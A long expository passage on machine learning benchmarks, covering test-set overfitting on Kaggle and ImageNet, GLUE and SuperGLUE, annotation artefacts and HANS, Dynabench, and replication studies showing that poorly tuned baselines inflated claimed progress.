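A new test set always differs somewhat from the old one. Kaggle contests avoid this problem. Like the Netflix Prize, they have public and private scores, usually from a random split of a single test set. A model that has overfitted should do better on the public part. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

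Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores rose together and stayed close. The exception had improperly split its test data into public and private sets. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, public and private scores in the four most popular contests differed by at most about one point. One of these contests had over 35,000 submissions. Five of the 34 contests had larger average gaps, but each had an obvious flaw, such as a public test set of 90 items or 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The researchers suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against overfitting.

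There were still signs of mild overfitting. Differences between the scores were often larger than a simple model of chance predicts, especially among the top submissions. Roelofs and colleagues attribute some of this to teams using similar software, which makes their errors correlated.

Individual teams can overfit. In a contest on detecting Higgs bosons, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, uses private scores because some human entries had overfitted the public ones. Kaggle's rules also discourage overfitting, since only the private score wins prizes. The Kaggle results are therefore weaker evidence about leaderboards that reward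 the public score.

### Why overfitting stayed small

One of several proposed explanations comes from Blum and Hardt, who suggest that people often unintentionally behave like the Ladder algorithm. If a team ignores every result that doesn't beat its previous best by a clear margin, small fluctuations in its scores cannot influence its choices.

Mania and colleagues argue that because models are similar to one another, testing another one adds little risk of overfitting. Accounting for this similarity gave them a fourfold improvement on the standard guarantee for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues add that researchers train models with similar methods on the same data and discard any that fit the training images badly. This produces a narrow range of models, which excludes the unusual ones that would overfit the test set most.

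Feldman and colleagues offer an explanation based on the number of categories. Learning that a guess is wrong reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question, but it eliminates only one option when there are 1,000 categories. They prove that, for an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the answers, the number of scores needed to overfit by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. They then attacked ImageNet using a good existing model, guessing only among the categories it ranked as most likely. Their best attack gained about 3 points from 5,000 scores. Researchers who were not trying to overfit would presumably gain less.

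Having many categories cannot be the whole explanation, because Roelofs and colleagues found a similar pattern in 40 contests that used a metric designed mainly for two categories. Similarity between models also seems less likely to explain the Kaggle results, since contestants used many kinds of model. Mania and colleagues expect that several explanations apply at once, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

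### Whether the gains meant better vision

A model can get its score without cheating and still be learning the peculiarities of ImageNet. Each photograph has one official label, although many show several objects. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of the images have more than one plausible label. In their hypothetical example, a program is shown a schnauzer sitting in a street and guesses two breeds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign. Every guess is reasonable, but the top-5 metric may still count the answer as wrong.

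Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the validation images and allowed several per image. Among the weaker half of their models, each point gained on the old labels corresponded to a gain of about 0.86 points on the new ones. Among the stronger half, the two scores were less closely related. They also scored the old labels against the new ones, as if the old labels were a model's answers, and several models scored higher. Once models outperform the old labels, they can lose points for correct answers or gain points by learning the labellers' habits. Beyer and colleagues concluded that the original labels might be nearing the end of their usefulness.

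The photographs are also unusually easy. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt used captions to find web images for the same categories, and models trained on ImageNet did much worse on these images. Shirali and Hardt attribute the difference to ImageNet's selection process, in which people looked at the pictures and favoured typical examples. Searching by caption alone brings in more variety.

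In practice, it matters more whether better ImageNet models also do better on the tasks people use them for. In 2023 Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt tested this in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* They took 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and trained each further on six practical tasks, tuning the training settings extensively for each model. For models above 70%, the table gives the average gain on each task per extra point of ImageNet accuracy.

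| Task | Gain per ImageNet point, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.29 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing cassava leaf disease | 0.02 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.01 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.00 |

Most models already scored above 99% on the satellite task, so they had little room to improve. That doesn't explain the eye disease result, because extra data, larger images and more varied training examples improved those models by at least 0.03 on a scale where the winning Kaggle entry scored 0.936. A newer design hardly helped. When Fang and colleagues repeated their procedure on CIFAR-10, they found a strong link with ImageNet scores. They suspect that ImageNet scores predict performance well on other images from the web but poorly on images from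 clinics, farms and satellites. They still call ImageNet a successful benchmark, because most methods that improved its scores probably help with some real task.

### ImageNot

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, asked whether researchers would have made the same progress with a different benchmark. They built a dataset with as many categories and about as many training images as ImageNet, but otherwise made it as different as they could. They excluded ImageNet's categories and chose arbitrary, mostly unrelated ones, such as "cleats" and "batter". Software selected the images from a web collection by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. A neural network correctly identified which of the two datasets an image came from 97% of the time.

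They then trained nine well-known designs on ImageNot from scratch, from AlexNet to models of the early 2020s. They started from the settings that had worked on ImageNet and fixed the tuning rules in advance, so that they could not keep adjusting a model until it ranked where they expected. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. But the nine models ranked in the same order on both datasets, and their relative gains over AlexNet were almost the same. On each dataset, the best model was right about one and a half times as often as AlexNet.

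This is good evidence that the main designs of the ImageNet years really did improve learning from web photographs. It is weaker evidence about small leads, because when Salaudeen and Hardt trained each model three times on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped. The ImageNot results also don't contradict those of Fang and colleagues, because ImageNot has about a million training images from the web, while their practical tasks had fewer than 50,000 each, mostly of kinds that are rare online.

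### Hardt's case for rankings

In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues from these results that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models. An accuracy of 83% on ImageNet fell to 72% on near-identical photographs, so the figure has little meaning away from the original images, but the order of the models was much more stable. He develops the argument in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), published as a book in 2026.

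Label errors show how models can keep their ranking even when their scores are wrong. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, a model that is right 80% of the time will score about 72%, and one that is right 70% of the time will score about 63%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks higher. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a benchmark may not need clean labels.

The argument requires errors that affect all models alike. Beyer and colleagues found that this assumption became doubtful near the top of the ImageNet table, where a model could gain by imitating mistakes in the labels. Rankings can also change with the task. *LOVM* (2023), a study of how to choose among models that connect images with text, found that ranking them by ImageNet accuracy did not capture how their order changed on other datasets. A ranking is also not enough for a clinic that needs to know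 how often a program will miss a melanoma, since the best available model may still be too inaccurate to use.

Hardt himself doubts that the stability of the ImageNet years extends to language models, partly because their training data is unknown. Language model benchmarks also often combine many tasks into one ranking, and he warns that adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the strongest ones. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tests, and the leaderboard averages their ranks. A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weak models are then added. They come last on the two tests A won but finish between B and A on the third, where A drops to fourth. A's average rank becomes 2.00, and B takes the lead with 1.67.

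## GLUE and the race on language benchmarks, 2018 to 2022

ImageNet measured one skill, recognising what a photograph shows. Language researchers wanted a score for how well a program understands English across different tasks. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) made the best-known early attempt in *GLUE*, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation. They combined nine existing datasets, kept most of the test answers private, and ranked models on a public leaderboard by their average score. They included some datasets with very few training examples to favour models that could apply what they had learned on one task to another.

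GLUE appeared as a new way of building language models was taking over. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train a large neural network on huge amounts of ordinary text, for example by having it fill in missing words. They then fine-tune the network by training it a little further on examples of a particular task. Google's BERT, released in October 2018, made this method famous.

### Nine tasks and one number

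Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how well people do on GLUE and compared their scores with BERT's. Where a task has two metrics, the table gives their average, as GLUE does.

| Task | What the model must decide | Training examples | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 66.4 | 60.5 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive? | 67,000 | 97.8 | 94.9 |
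| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 83.6 | 87.4 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 7,000 | 92.7 | 87.1 |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 364,000 | 70.0 | 80.7 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 92.4 | 86.3 |
| QNLI | Does this sentence answer the question? | 105,000 | 91.2 | 92.7 |
| RTE | Does one text imply another? | 2,500 | 93.6 | 70.1 |
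| WNLI | What does a pronoun refer to? | 634 | 95.9 | 65.1 |
| **GLUE score** | | | **87.1** | **80.5** |

The GLUE score is an average that gives every task the same weight, whatever the size of its test set. QQP has 391,000 test items and WNLI has 146, so seven more right answers on WNLI raise a model's GLUE score by half a point, while seven more on QQP make practically no difference. The average also mixes units, because most tasks are scored by counting right answers but CoLA and STS-B use correlations. A point on one task is therefore not equivalent to a point on another.

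Nangia and Bowman estimated human performance by paying online workers to label up to 500 test items per task. The workers read brief instructions and practised on 20 examples. Five of them labelled each item, and the majority answer counted. Nangia and Bowman called the result a conservative estimate. On CoLA, for instance, linguistics PhD students had scored higher, at 71.3. On items where all five workers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT averaged 83.5.

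BERT also had far more training examples than the human workers. It had trained on 364,000 question pairs from QQP, while the workers had 20 examples and instructions that did not quite match the official labels. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on at most 500 examples per task, its score fell to 68.5. A model that passed the human score of 87.1 was better than briefly trained workers at reproducing the labels in these datasets, which is a much smaller achievement than understanding English as well as people do.

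The best GLUE score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by late May 2019. Microsoft reported that its model MT-DNN passed the human estimate on 6 June, with 87.6. Until then, leading models had done no better on WNLI than always giving the more common answer, which scores 65.1. A new method for pronouns raised MT-DNN's WNLI score to 89.0. This added about 2.7 points to its GLUE average, which would otherwise have been about 84.9, below the human estimate.

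GLUE also came with a diagnostic set of 1,100 examples, which experts wrote to test particular points of grammar, logic and general knowledge. This set did not count towards the ranking. In mid-2019, when the top GLUE score was above the human estimate, models reached only 0.42 on the diagnostic set, compared with 0.80 for people, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.

### SuperGLUE

These last figures come from *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a harder successor to GLUE. The organisers asked other researchers for tasks, received about 30 proposals, and tried the suitable ones on BERT and human workers. They kept eight tasks that people could do well and BERT could not. In one of them, COPA, the model reads a sentence such as "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and chooses the more likely cause, either that the sun was rising or that somebody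 had cut the grass. To limit overfitting, the organisers allowed each user six submissions a month.

On SuperGLUE, people scored 89.8 and an improved version of BERT scored 71.5. Wang and colleagues expected the gap to be challenging to close, but models closed it in about 20 months. In January 2021 Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 89.9, and a combination of several DeBERTa models scored 90.3, as the industry news site Gilbane reported. One more correct answer on SuperGLUE's smallest task, which has 146 test items, would raise the overall score by almost 0.1 points, the single model's lead over people.

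### Predicting the answer from half the question

Four of GLUE's nine tasks involve natural language inference. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis. In the usual version, it chooses one of three labels: entailment (the hypothesis must be true), contradiction (it must be false) or neutral (it might be either). Answering correctly should require reading the premise.

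Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple program that was given only the hypothesis. On SNLI, a large inference dataset, it chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, the source of GLUE's MNLI task, the figures were about 53% and 35%. If the program guessed at random whenever the hypothesis contained no usable clue, these scores imply that about half of the SNLI items and 30% of the MultiNLI items contained one.

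The clues came from how people had written the data. Workers saw a premise and had to invent one hypothesis for each label, and many took shortcuts. To contradict a premise, they often added a word such as "not" or "nobody". For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or a cause, and for an entailed one, they replaced specific words with general ones. The instructions for SNLI gave the example of two dogs running through a field, which implies that there are animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" then became signs of entailment. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts.

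They then split the test items into those their program had answered correctly and those it had not. The best of three leading models scored 93% on the first group of SNLI items and 73% on the second. On MultiNLI it scored about 87% and 64%. These models clearly used the premise, since 64% is far above chance, but the artefacts raised their overall scores considerably.

Later models may have relied less on the hypothesis alone. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premises from MultiNLI items, and BERT and two of its successors fell to about 35%, roughly what a model would score by always giving the most common label. An older type of model still scored 45%. This is limited evidence, because the models had trained with premises and a missing premise was unfamiliar input. They might still have used the artefacts when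 both sentences were present.

### Who paid whom

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for a different shortcut. They suspected that models answered "entailment" whenever the words of the hypothesis all appeared in the premise. Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 items, half of which this shortcut gets wrong. For example:

- Premise: The actor was paid by the judge.
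- Hypothesis: The actor paid the judge.

A premise in which the judge paid the actor does not imply the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model that only compares words still answers "entailment", because "actor", "paid" and "judge" appear in both sentences. This shortcut would give the right answer if the premise were "The judge was paid by the actor", and such cases are far more common in ordinary data. In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 examples fit the shortcut and 261 contradict it.

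HANS also covers two narrower versions of the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, where it reached 84%, then tested it on HANS. Guessing would score 50% in each column.

| Shortcut: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | An item it gets wrong | BERT where the shortcut works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
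| an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| a complete clause or phrase of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

On passive sentences like the one about the judge, BERT got almost none of the non-entailed items right. Online workers scored 76% on HANS, and linguists scored 97%. The workers did equally well on entailed and non-entailed items, so they were not using the shortcut.

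HANS also changed the ranking of the models, which the new ImageNet photographs had not done. SPINN, a model that uses a sentence's grammatical structure, scored lowest of the four models tested on MultiNLI, at 67%. It came second to BERT on the items where the shortcuts fail, although its average there was only about 6%.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 sentences in the style of HANS to BERT's training data. Its accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI only went from 84.1% to 84.4%. MultiNLI accuracy therefore barely measured whether a model could tell who had paid whom. But the extra training did not always teach the general rule. When it left out passive sentences with the answer "entailment", BERT got all of those wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never implies the hypothesis.

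### Qualities that a ranking ignores

Even a test without artefacts would leave out much of what people want from a model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) use microeconomics to make this argument in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*. They treat a leaderboard as a consumer whose rankings are its preferences, and compare these with the preferences of people who use language models.

A leaderboard rewards higher accuracy only when it improves a model's rank. Suppose the simple methods for a task score 78% and 81% and the best large model scores 92%. Many users would welcome a small, fast model that scores 85%, but it would not top the leaderboard. The ranking also leaves out what users pay for computing power and how long they wait for answers, so the top model may be too expensive for most people to run. Fairness and the ability to handle unusual inputs don't affect the ranking either, unless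 the test measures them.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that people already build efficient models. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster, and keeps 97% of its language performance. But the two argue that leaderboards add no incentive to build such models. They would require submitters to report each model's size, speed and energy use. Because users want different things, they would let users set their own weights rather than propose a better single ranking.

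SuperGLUE had already required anyone who wanted test scores to also run Winogender, a test of whether a model's answers change with the gender of a pronoun. Bowman and Dahl (2021) found in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a large majority of papers with SuperGLUE test scores left out the Winogender results. The measure was also easy to misread. BERT gave the same answer for both genders 97.8% of the time, but its accuracy was 51.7%, close to guessing.

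### Unlimited training text

Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, objects to comparing models trained on very different amounts of text. Google's T5 scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE in late 2019, about 20 points above BERT's score a few months earlier. The two models have similar designs and training methods, and Linzen attributes the gain mainly to scale. By his estimate, BERT had trained on 3.3 billion words and T5 on about 130 billion. A person hears or reads fewer than 100 million words before adulthood.

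A leaderboard that doesn't account for this difference compares combinations of design, data and computing power, so it cannot show which design learns best. A model that learned well from 50 million words would rank far below T5, so researchers would have little reason to develop it. Linzen accepts that the ranking is useful to an engineer who just wants the best available model, but he is concerned with the scientific goal of building machines that learn language as people do.

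One objection to comparing children and models by word count is that children also see and touch the world. Linzen doubts that this could make up for a thousandfold difference and suggests testing it. He proposes additional leaderboards with a standard training text in several sizes, some below 100 million words. He also wants experts to write the tests, and no fine-tuning on the benchmark itself, so that models cannot learn its artefacts.

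### Whether a finite test can measure understanding

The objections so far allow that a better general test could be built, but Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no such test is possible. Their title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary, and a door marked "Everything Else" opens to the outdoors.

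Raji and colleagues argue that every benchmark is a specific collection of data that particular people chose for practical reasons. A general measure of language understanding would base its tasks on a theory of what understanding involves, but GLUE's tasks are a convenience sample. All are in English and require a judgement about one or two sentences, and none tests how meaning depends on the situation in which somebody speaks. Some also require knowledge of the world, which has no natural limit. They think that adding tasks cannot solve the problem, just as adding rooms would not complete Grover's museum.

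They mistakenly describe GLUE's tasks as a selection from 30 proposals, which was the procedure for SuperGLUE. The mistake does not affect their argument, because GLUE's makers were no more systematic in choosing existing datasets that researchers already found challenging and interesting.

Raji and colleagues also worry about how people use the scores. Microsoft, for example, called DeBERTa's SuperGLUE result an important milestone toward general AI. Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for specific, practical tasks. For broad questions, they recommend other methods, such as analysing errors, auditing a system's effects on different groups, or removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

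Their argument is a good reason not to treat a high GLUE score as proof of general understanding, but it does not show that the score is uninformative about other tasks. Every benchmark is finite, and experiments are needed to find out whether its results predict performance elsewhere.

### A test that changes with the models

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, responded to saturation and artefacts by giving up the fixed test. Dynabench is a website on which people try to fool current models. It works in rounds:

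1. A person sees a text and writes a question or statement about it.
2. A strong model answers immediately.
3. If the model is wrong, other people check that the item is valid and the person's own answer is right.
4. The valid items become test and training data.
5. Researchers train a better model, which becomes the target of the next round.

The first four tasks were natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. An earlier inference dataset collected in this way supplied the first three rounds of the inference task. Models that could score above 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI did not exceed 50% on the second and third of these rounds.

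Bowman and Dahl agree about the problem but reject this solution. Suppose models A and B both answer 90% of ordinary questions correctly but make unrelated mistakes. If people collect only questions that A gets wrong, A scores 0% on the new test and B about 90%, although neither is better. Researchers can therefore reach the top by building a model that is different from the target model but no better. The method may also leave out skills that the target model already has, even if they are essential to the task. Kiela and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by using two models of different designs as targets in the fourth round.

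### Four criteria for a fixed test

Bowman and Dahl would rather repair static benchmarks. They propose four criteria and believe that, in 2021, no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all of them.

The first is validity, which requires varied test items without artefacts that a model could use to guess the answer. The second is reliable labels. People reasonably disagree about many items, such as whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich", and one study found that about 20% of items in several inference datasets were significantly ambiguous. A model can learn from the training data which answer most people give, and so outscore any one person without understanding the sentences better.

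The third criterion is that a benchmark should have enough test items to detect the differences that matter. This gets more expensive as models improve. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but detecting it takes about twelve times as many items by the usual standard error formula. Bowman and Dahl put the increase at a hundredfold. They calculate that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. The last criterion is that a benchmark should reveal harmful social biases and not reward them. Since nobody can list every such bias, Bowman and Dahl suggest attaching separate bias tests that maintainers can update.

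### Underclaiming

Bowman also thought that some critics had overcorrected. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) complains that researchers often cited the failures of old models as though they applied to new ones. For example, a 2017 experiment used SQuAD, a reading test in which the model finds the answer to a question in a passage, and showed that adding a misleading sentence to the passage made the models of the time fail badly. Papers were still citing this result as a fact about current systems in 2020, when newer models had already done much better. Bowman names Linzen's paper as an example.

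| Model | Year | Score on SQuAD | Score with a misleading sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 |

These figures are some of the best evidence that the race produced real improvement. The standard score rose by 8 points and the score on the harder version by 30, so the newer models had improved on more than the original questions. The HANS results need the same caution because they describe models from 2019 and earlier.

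Bowman sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT. BERT had scored slightly worse than chance on SuperGLUE's pronoun task, while DeBERTa reached 96%. Bowman argues that underclaiming, or understating what current systems can do, does practical harm. A company that sees a system working well will stop listening to researchers who insist it understands nothing, including when they warn about its biases. Underclaiming will also, he says, leave society badly prepared for more capable systems.

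### What became of the remedies

SuperGLUE is now mostly of historical interest. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark records, lists a top score of 91.3 from October 2022 and no meaningful new submissions since that year. According to the site, developers of leading models turned to other tests, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The field therefore kept using the kind of broad, fixed benchmark that Raji and colleagues had criticised.

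Dynabench did not replace the earlier benchmarks. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) let anyone set up a task on the platform with a short configuration file. But *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that most Dynabench tasks still reported no human score, which made it hard to tell how far models were from human performance.

Some projects put other proposals into practice. Stanford's HELM, first released in 2022, reported fairness, bias and efficiency alongside accuracy, much as both Ethayarajh and Jurafsky and Bowman and Dahl had wanted. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, applied an idea like Linzen's by limiting training text to 100 million words or fewer.

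Researchers found a second use for GLUE in testing very small models. *EmbBERT* (2025) describes a language model for devices with less than 2 MB of memory. GLUE's tasks are still difficult for models that small. Because the official test answers remain private, the researchers scored their models on the validation set, as earlier work had done.

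## Small gains, peer review and failed replications, 2017 to 2026

Years of reuse did little damage to ImageNet's test set, so its scores were mostly sound. But a sound score can still support a false claim about a new method, because the method's lead depends partly on the score of the older method it is compared with, called the baseline. If researchers ran the baseline badly, or copied its score from someone who did, the lead may disappear once someone runs both methods with equal care. From 2017 onwards, several teams repeated published comparisons to find out how often this happens.

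### An old language model with new settings

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three designs for programs that predict the next word of a text. The LSTM dates from 1997. The other two, the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) and NAS, date from 2016, and papers had reported much better scores for them than for the LSTM. An automatic search had picked NAS from thousands of candidates.

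The benchmark was the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. Its metric is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses among at each step, so lower is better.

A model's perplexity depends partly on its hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Melis and colleagues gave all three designs the same number of weights and used the same software to search for each one's best settings on the validation set. The search took about 1,500 trials for one LSTM.

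| Design | Published perplexity | After equal tuning, 24 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 (2014), 69.0 (2016) | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0, or 62.4 for a larger version | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest of the three designs, moved from last place to first. An LSTM with 10 million weights reached a perplexity of 59.6, better than any published score for the other two. Retraining a model from a different random starting point typically changed its perplexity by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable.

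Results on a second collection of text, Wikitext-2, show how much the settings matter. An LSTM scored 76.3 with settings chosen for the Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings chosen for Wikitext-2. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three designs on the same data. On a third benchmark, predicting single characters, the LSTM and the RHN were nearly tied. The best published RHN score remained ahead of both, probably because Melis and colleagues had trained their models for only about a tenth as long.

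They could not rule out that their procedure favoured the LSTM. They think it more likely that the RHN had less room for improvement because its inventors had already tuned it thoroughly, which is hard to avoid when developing a new design.

### Fourteen ways to compare images

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, for uses such as image search and face recognition. Researchers in this area compete mainly over the loss, the formula that training tries to make as small as possible. The classic contrastive loss, from 2006, is

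loss = max(0, d₁ − a) + max(0, b − d₂),

where d₁ is the distance between two images of the same class and d₂ the distance between two of different classes. The loss is zero once the first pair is closer than a and the second is further apart than b. The equally old triplet loss compares the two distances directly, as max(0, d₁ − d₂ + m). It requires an image to be closer to one of its own class than to one of another class by at least a margin m.

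Later papers often reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested 14 methods on three standard datasets. They used the same network for every method, tuned each one with 50 rounds of automatic search on validation data, and averaged ten training runs. For some of the methods, the table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

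| Method | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network before metric learning | | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive loss | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet loss | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

On the bird dataset, the contrastive loss scored higher than all 13 other methods. On the car and product datasets, it trailed the best methods by three to four points, more than chance would explain, so the field had made some progress in 13 years. CosFace and ArcFace, which led on those two datasets, came from face recognition research, and metric learning papers had consistently left such methods out of their comparisons.

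Musgrave and colleagues traced the published gains to several practices. Some papers used a better network for their own method than for its rivals. A widely cited 2017 paper compared its method on ResNet50 with rivals on the older GoogleNet. On the bird dataset, ResNet50 scored 7.6 points higher than GoogleNet even without training for the task. One paper's code contained an adjustment worth two points that the paper did not mention. Most papers had no validation set, so researchers checked the test score throughout training and reported the best one.

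The low baseline scores seem to have come partly from a 2016 paper. Its version of the triplet loss used a small fraction of the available image combinations and set the margin to 1, when the best value is usually about 0.1. Later authors mostly copied its numbers instead of running the old losses themselves.

### Recommending what is popular

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 for papers that proposed neural networks for recommender systems, which suggest products, films or articles. They found 18 and could reproduce the results of seven. For the other 11, they could not get working code or suitable data, even after writing to the authors and waiting 30 days.

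They then compared the seven methods, using the settings their authors had reported, with simple alternatives, such as recommending items that people with similar histories liked or recommending the most popular items to everyone. They tried 35 combinations of settings for each alternative that had adjustable ones. Six of the seven neural methods often lost to at least one simple method. The seventh, Mult-VAE, beat all the simple methods by 10% to 20%, but was not consistently better than SLIM, a linear method from 2011.

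The oddest case was SpectralCF, which beat the best simple method by about 50% on the training and test split its authors had published. Popular films were far more common in that test set than they would be in a random split. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data at random, as the authors reported doing, SpectralCF did about as well as recommending the most popular films to everyone and much worse than the other simple methods. The authors did not explain the difference when asked.

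Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call such results "phantom progress". They note that many later papers used one of the seven methods, neural collaborative filtering, as their baseline, so a new neural network that beats it may still be worse than a simple method that neither paper tested. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

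### Unequal tuning

In all three areas, authors had put much more work into their own method than into the one they compared it with. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of each varies with its settings along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The authors try fifty settings for the new method and one for the old. The best of the fifty should be about 2.25 standard deviations above average, as with the fifty equally good digit readers. That is 2.25 points here, so the new method appears to lead by about that much.

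This lead would persist on new data, unlike a lucky score, because the chosen settings do make the program more accurate. The mistake is to credit the new method with a gain that came from the search for settings. Only tuning the old method just as thoroughly would reveal that mistake.

A field's test sets can therefore be trustworthy even when its claims of progress are not. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) found this combination in *Are We Learning Yet?*, a review of 107 papers that had examined evaluation in areas from translation to robotics. Poorly tuned baselines were a problem in many areas. In one comparison of document search methods, a non-neural method from 2004 beat every neural approach developed up to 2019. Logistic regression matched deep networks on tables of clinical data.

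Some differences in scores came from details that papers seldom report. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, one algorithm scored nearly 2,000 points in one team's code and 500 in another's. More of the advantage that the algorithm PPO had over its predecessor, TRPO, came from extra adjustments in the code than from the new algorithm itself. In machine translation, changing how the software prepared the text could change a system's score on BLEU, the usual metric, by up to 1.8 points, while first and second place on one translation benchmark were 0.14 points apart.

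The review shows that these faults also occurred outside recommender systems and metric learning. It does not measure how common they are, because researchers are more likely to examine an area when they already suspect a problem.

### Why authors and reviewers accept it

Tuning a baseline takes time and computing power, and a well-tuned baseline makes the new method look worse. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, argue that reviewers add to the problem by favoring technical novelty. A team that gains two points by adjusting the learning rate has little to publish, but if it also changes the network, it can present that change as the cause of the gain.

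An ablation study removes one change at a time to measure what each contributes. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that papers too often propose several changes without an ablation study. They suggest that reviewers ask themselves whether they would have accepted the paper if its authors had done a worse job. By that standard, reviewers should prefer a paper that reports one simple idea and two negative results to one that bundles three ideas together for the same gain.

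They suspect that the field's rapid growth has made matters worse by leaving fewer experienced reviewers for each paper. Large conferences use software to match thousands of submissions with reviewers, who may know little about the subject. A best score is an argument that such reviewers can check at a glance. Students also have a reason to choose leaderboard projects, which offer a clear goal and a good chance of a result before the next deadline. A programme manager with long-term aims chose the tasks for DARPA's speech contests, but nobody has that role for the field as a whole today.

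Lipton and Steinhardt take the case against stricter standards seriously. The 2012 AlexNet paper introduced several techniques without ablation studies, and some later proved unnecessary. But its results were so important, and its experiments so expensive, that waiting for those studies might not have been worth it. They also consider that perhaps some researchers should build systems while others work out why they succeed. Lipton and Steinhardt reply that the checks often take only a few extra days, and that careful experiments on how to train networks had helped make deep learning successful.

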